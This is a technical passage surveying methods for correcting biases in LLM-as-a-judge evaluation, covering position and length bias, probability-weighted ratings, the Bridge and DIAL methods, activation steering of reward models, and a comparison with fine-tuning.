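An evaluator can estimate a judge's position bias without human labels, because swapping two responses changes their order but not their quality. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026) shows that an evaluator can also estimate the bias without swapping. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and sees the first-named response first each time. Adding the log-odds for the first response across the three comparisons cancels the responses' qualities and leaves three times the order effect.

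Length is different because it belongs to the response. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, analyse the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds for A = quality of A − quality of B + c × (length of A − length of B) + order term,

where c is the judge's taste for length. Suppose A is one unit longer than B, and the judge's log-odds for A are 1 after removing the order effect. At least three explanations fit:

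- A is better by 1, and the judge doesn't care about length (c = 0).
- The responses are equally good, and c = 1.
- A is worse by 0.5, and c = 1.5.

More comparisons can't determine c, the weight on length, because any increase in c can be offset by lowering the quality of every response in proportion to its length, which leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. A statistical program can still estimate c by making an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated, but the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

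Xu and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on sets of text answers, and measured what share of the best answers it recovered.

| Test | Does length go with quality? | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from true and false statements, judged by Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| SummEval summaries, rated by people | Yes | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar answers, ranked by GPT-4 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.52 |

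In the first test, the researchers had added empty elaboration to answers at random, so the assumption was true by design. The correction also helped four other inexpensive judges in that test, but most of the stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all the best answers without it. On real summaries, the correction removed some of the effect of quality along with the effect of length.

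An evaluator can measure a judge's length bias, c, without human labels by writing the same content in a terse and a verbose version and having the judge compare them. The quality terms cancel, so the verdict depends only on c and the order in which the versions are presented. With this design, Xu and colleagues could estimate c from the comparisons alone. When they ignored which versions shared the same content, even 26 times as many comparisons contained no information about c.

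But this design assumes that the two versions are equally good, which only people can confirm. Controlled edits can show how strongly a judge rewards a style but, as with length-controlled scoring, not how far people share that preference. For images, an evaluator could show a judge the same picture at two levels of saturation, but would still need people to say which level they prefer.

A few trusted labels can at least show whether a correction helps. Xu and colleagues suggest applying the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with these labels at least as often as the uncorrected ones do. In 6,000 simulated decisions at each label budget of 10 or more, this rule never let through a harmful correction. With 40 labels, it let through a helpful one 59% of the time. The labels can come from people or a stronger judge, though the judge may share the bias.

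With enough human labels, researchers can fit the correction directly. LLMBar is a set of human-labeled text pairs, some of which were built so that the worse answer looks more attractive. Fitting length and format effects to the labels raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people on one such subset from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, agreement hardly changed, going from 94% to 93%.

### Using all of the judge's probabilities

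When a judge rates a response, it first computes a probability for each possible rating, and the usual procedure keeps only the most likely one. The simplest improvement is to use the probability-weighted mean instead, which needs no human labels. Suppose the judge gives one response a 4 with 60% probability and a 5 with 40%, and another response a 4 with 60% and a 3 with 40%. The most likely rating is 4 for both, so they tie, but their means are 4.4 and 3.6.

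*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares the two procedures for four judges on two sets of text pairs, RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With pointwise ratings from 1 to 9 and no written reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. With the top choice, GPT-4o rated the two responses equally in 17% of pairs, and each tie counts as half right. The mean picked the right response in 72% of those pairs, which adds 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 of the 4 points. The same calculation gives 6.7 of Llama's 7.1 points. Using the mean will therefore not correct a judge that confidently scores the invented park name higher.

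Written reasoning reduces the benefit of taking the mean because the judge commits to one line of argument before it gives a rating. For GPT-4o's pointwise ratings on RewardBench, reasoning cut the typical spread of the probabilities by more than half. When Llama-3.1-8B used the mean, its accuracy was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without. But small judges that had to name a winner directly were often less accurate without reasoning. Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

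Because nothing in the method is fitted, it doesn't need refitting when the evaluated models or the annotators change, but it also can't adapt to a particular group of people. It requires the token probabilities or enough repeated samples to estimate them. The tests cover only text.

### Modelling how a judge differs from people

Maia Polo and colleagues use human labels to estimate how a judge's scores relate to people's. Their method, Bridge, assumes that

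judge's score = β × human score + γ × features of the response.

The features might include length, bold text or sentiment. The method first converts the judge's probabilities into a score, which for a choice between two options is simply the log-odds. It then finds the β and γ that best predict the human labels, along with the cut-offs that separate one verdict from the next. To predict what people would choose, it reverses the formula:

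human score = (judge's score − γ × features) / β.

Suppose a judge gives A an 88% chance of beating B, which is a log-odds score of 2. With β = 2 and no features, the human score is 1 and the corrected probability is 73%. The judge was overconfident, but the correction doesn't change the winner. Now suppose the judge undervalues length, with γ = −1, and A is one unit longer. If the judge slightly favours B, giving A a score of −0.4, the corrected score is (−0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.3. This gives A a 57% chance of winning, which reverses the verdict.

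The Bridge study tested six judges on text, using 2,780 human ratings of four models' answers from BigGen Bench and 5,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, Bridge improved calibration, accuracy and the fit to human labels compared with the judges' raw probabilities. An ordinary logistic regression on those probabilities also improved on them, and Bridge clearly beat the regression only on BigGen Bench. Without features, Bridge only rescales the scores and moves the cut-offs. It can turn a 4 into a 3 but can't reorder responses, so it wouldn't change best-of-N selection.

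Finding the features that matter takes far more labels. Half of the data revealed only 60% of the differences found in the full data on BigGen Bench, and only 46% on Chatbot Arena. With the full data, all six judges seemed to undervalue length compared with people. On Chatbot Arena they also undervalued creative and engaging answers and overvalued bold text.

The finding on length conflicts with the usual view that judges overvalue length, and part of it may come from the method. The statistical model has no term for random differences between a judge's scores and people's. If people reward length, and a judge rewards it equally but adds noise to its scores, length will help predict people's choices even after accounting for the judge's score. The method then wrongly shows that the judge undervalues length. This false effect grows as the judge gets noisier. The estimated gap on Chatbot Arena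 is almost four times as large for GPT-4.1-nano as for GPT-4.1, which is what noise would produce. Maia Polo and colleagues caution that their estimates describe associations, not causes, and depend on the statistical model being roughly right.

On BigGen Bench, the test prompts were new, but the answers came from the same four models as in the fitting data. The experiment therefore shows that the correction transfers to new prompts, but doesn't test it on new models or annotators. If a new model writes in an unfamiliar style, the correction could need a feature the developer hasn't included. The researchers think the method could be extended to images, but expect useful features to be harder to define.

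### Starting from the judges' shared ranking

Cai and colleagues designed DIAL for cases with many judges and few human comparisons. It estimates and removes each judge's order effect, finds the ranking the judges share, and then uses the human comparisons to adjust that ranking. DIAL ranks whole models, so it predicts the same preference between two models whatever the prompt and can't pick the best of 16 responses from one model. It is closer to a leaderboard method than to a correction of individual verdicts.

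In the version that relies fully on the judges, human comparisons set only the scale of the shared scores. With 20 models, a method that uses only human comparisons has to estimate 19 numbers instead of one. If the judges' scores are right apart from their scale, the human-only method in theory has 19 times as much expected excess error. But changing the scale can't reorder the models, except by reversing the whole list, so any bias that the judges share stays in the ranking, as it does with UDA's consensus. If the best rescaling of the judges' scores still predicts human choices with a loss 0.01 above the minimum, relying fully on the judges is better than the human-only method only up to about 900 human comparisons.

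The adaptive version lets human comparisons change the shared ranking too. It sets the judges' weight by estimating how well each candidate weight would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three text datasets covering 20, 6 and 5 models. On Chatbot Arena, the largest, DIAL's rankings agreed well with held-out human votes even with few human comparisons to learn from. The human-only method failed in some trials with fewer than 800 comparisons, because a model that wins or loses every comparison has no finite Bradley-Terry score. With 800 or more comparisons, a simpler method that fits the judges' shared scores to a human ranking did about as well as DIAL. It improved Kendall's tau by only 0.017 to 0.056 over human comparisons alone, so DIAL is mainly useful when human labels are scarce.

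A new model can join the ranking once the judges have compared it with others, since the theory doesn't require human comparisons for every model. Changing the prompts is riskier. The researchers divided Chatbot Arena into 6,910 English and 828 non-English records. Even with all the available non-English training labels, a statistical test rejected the judges' shared ranking as a match for human preferences in every split where it could run. When the researchers re-estimated the shared ranking from non-English prompts alone, the test no longer rejected it in any split. They have not tested the method on images.

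### Steering a grader with 80 examples

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) is the only one of these works with results on images. Its method changes the internal state of a vision-language model while leaving the weights as they are:

1. The model reads a small set of examples with the right verdicts, and the developer records the outputs of its *attention heads*, the components that pass information between tokens.
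2. The developer averages these outputs over the examples and searches for the heads that are most useful for grading.
3. When the model grades a new response, the stored averages replace the outputs of those heads. The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response meets the criterion.

To test it, the researchers built PreferenceHack, which has six parts, each with 80 examples for steering and 920 for testing. Three parts contain only text. In the other three, each image has a correct caption and a false one, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote the false caption to be longer, more list-like or more positive. The table shows how often each grader preferred the correct caption.

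| Grader | False caption longer | False caption as a list | False caption more positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 55.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 18.8% | 48.3% | 82.2% |
| Same model, 8 examples in the prompt | 25.4% | 53.9% | 80.6% |
| Same model, steered | 84.3% | 75.5% | 91.8% |

The large gain on long captions doesn't show that the grader learned to check the image, because the longer caption is always the false one in both the examples and the test. A grader that learned only to prefer short captions would also do very well, but it would fail on pairs where the longer caption is accurate, which PreferenceHack doesn't include. The paper's formatting code for PreferenceHack also returns an empty list of images. This code may apply only to the text parts, but if the researchers used it for all six parts, the graders received no images.

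The labels come from how the researchers built the pairs, not from people's choices. Multimodal RewardBench includes human preferences, so it is a better test of agreement with people. With up to 130 examples per category, steering raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy on that benchmark from 66.9% to 69.3%. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 79.6% to 98.2%, which accounts for most of the gain in the average across categories. Accuracy on the preference pairs rose only from 64.9% to 65.8%, and accuracy on general correctness fell from 65.9% to 63.3%. The researchers suggest that a few examples can define a narrow criterion such as safety better than a broad one.

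The paper's comparisons with GPT-4o need caution because the paper reports 48.1% for GPT-4o on the preference pairs, whereas Yasunaga and colleagues measured 69.0% on the full set.

If the annotators' standards change, a developer can collect new examples and repeat the procedure without retraining the model. But steering requires access to the model's internal state, so it can't be used on closed models.

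### Compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning stores people's preferences in the judge's weights, so it can change any verdict without a list of features. It needs access to the weights and usually many labels. Among these works, only *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* directly compares fine-tuning with steering, using the text benchmark RewardBench. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 130 examples with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, raised accuracy from 72.0% to 73.6%. Steering reached 77.2%, and 76.1% with only 12 examples. The comparison covers only one fine-tuning setup with very little data, so it doesn't show how well fine-tuning works with tens of thousands of labels. Fine-tuning can help more with a large collection of preferences, as UnifiedReward's lead over its starting model on generated images suggests.

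| Method | Human labels in the tests | Access to the judge | Can it reorder responses to one prompt? | Tested on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the judge's probabilities | None | Probabilities or repeated samples | Yes, mostly by breaking ties | No |
| Bridge without features | 20–320 | Probabilities or repeated samples | No | No |
| Bridge with features | Several thousand | Probabilities or repeated samples | Yes | No |
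| DIAL | Up to 3,200 | Verdicts | No, it ranks models | No |
| Steering | 80–130 per category, many of them constructed | Internal state | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 130 in the direct comparison | Weights | Yes | Not in the direct comparison |

A developer who wants to improve best-of-N selection with a closed judge and a few hundred labels has few options. Using the mean takes little effort and can break ties. Bridge with one or two features could correct a bias the developer already suspects, such as a bias toward longer responses, but a few hundred labels are too few to search through dozens of features. With an open judge, steering is worth trying for a narrow criterion, provided the examples include pairs in which the usual cue favors the worse response.

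None of these works fits a correction to one group of annotators and tests it on another. The opposed American and Chinese ratings in *Jury Duty* suggest that such a correction could fail badly on the second group, so developers should check a correction on fresh labels from the intended annotators. As with corrected averages, these labels should cover the responses that the grader selects. For responses with a predicted 80% chance of being preferred, 100 labels measure the true rate with a standard error of about 4 points, which is enough to detect a fall to 65% but not to 77%.
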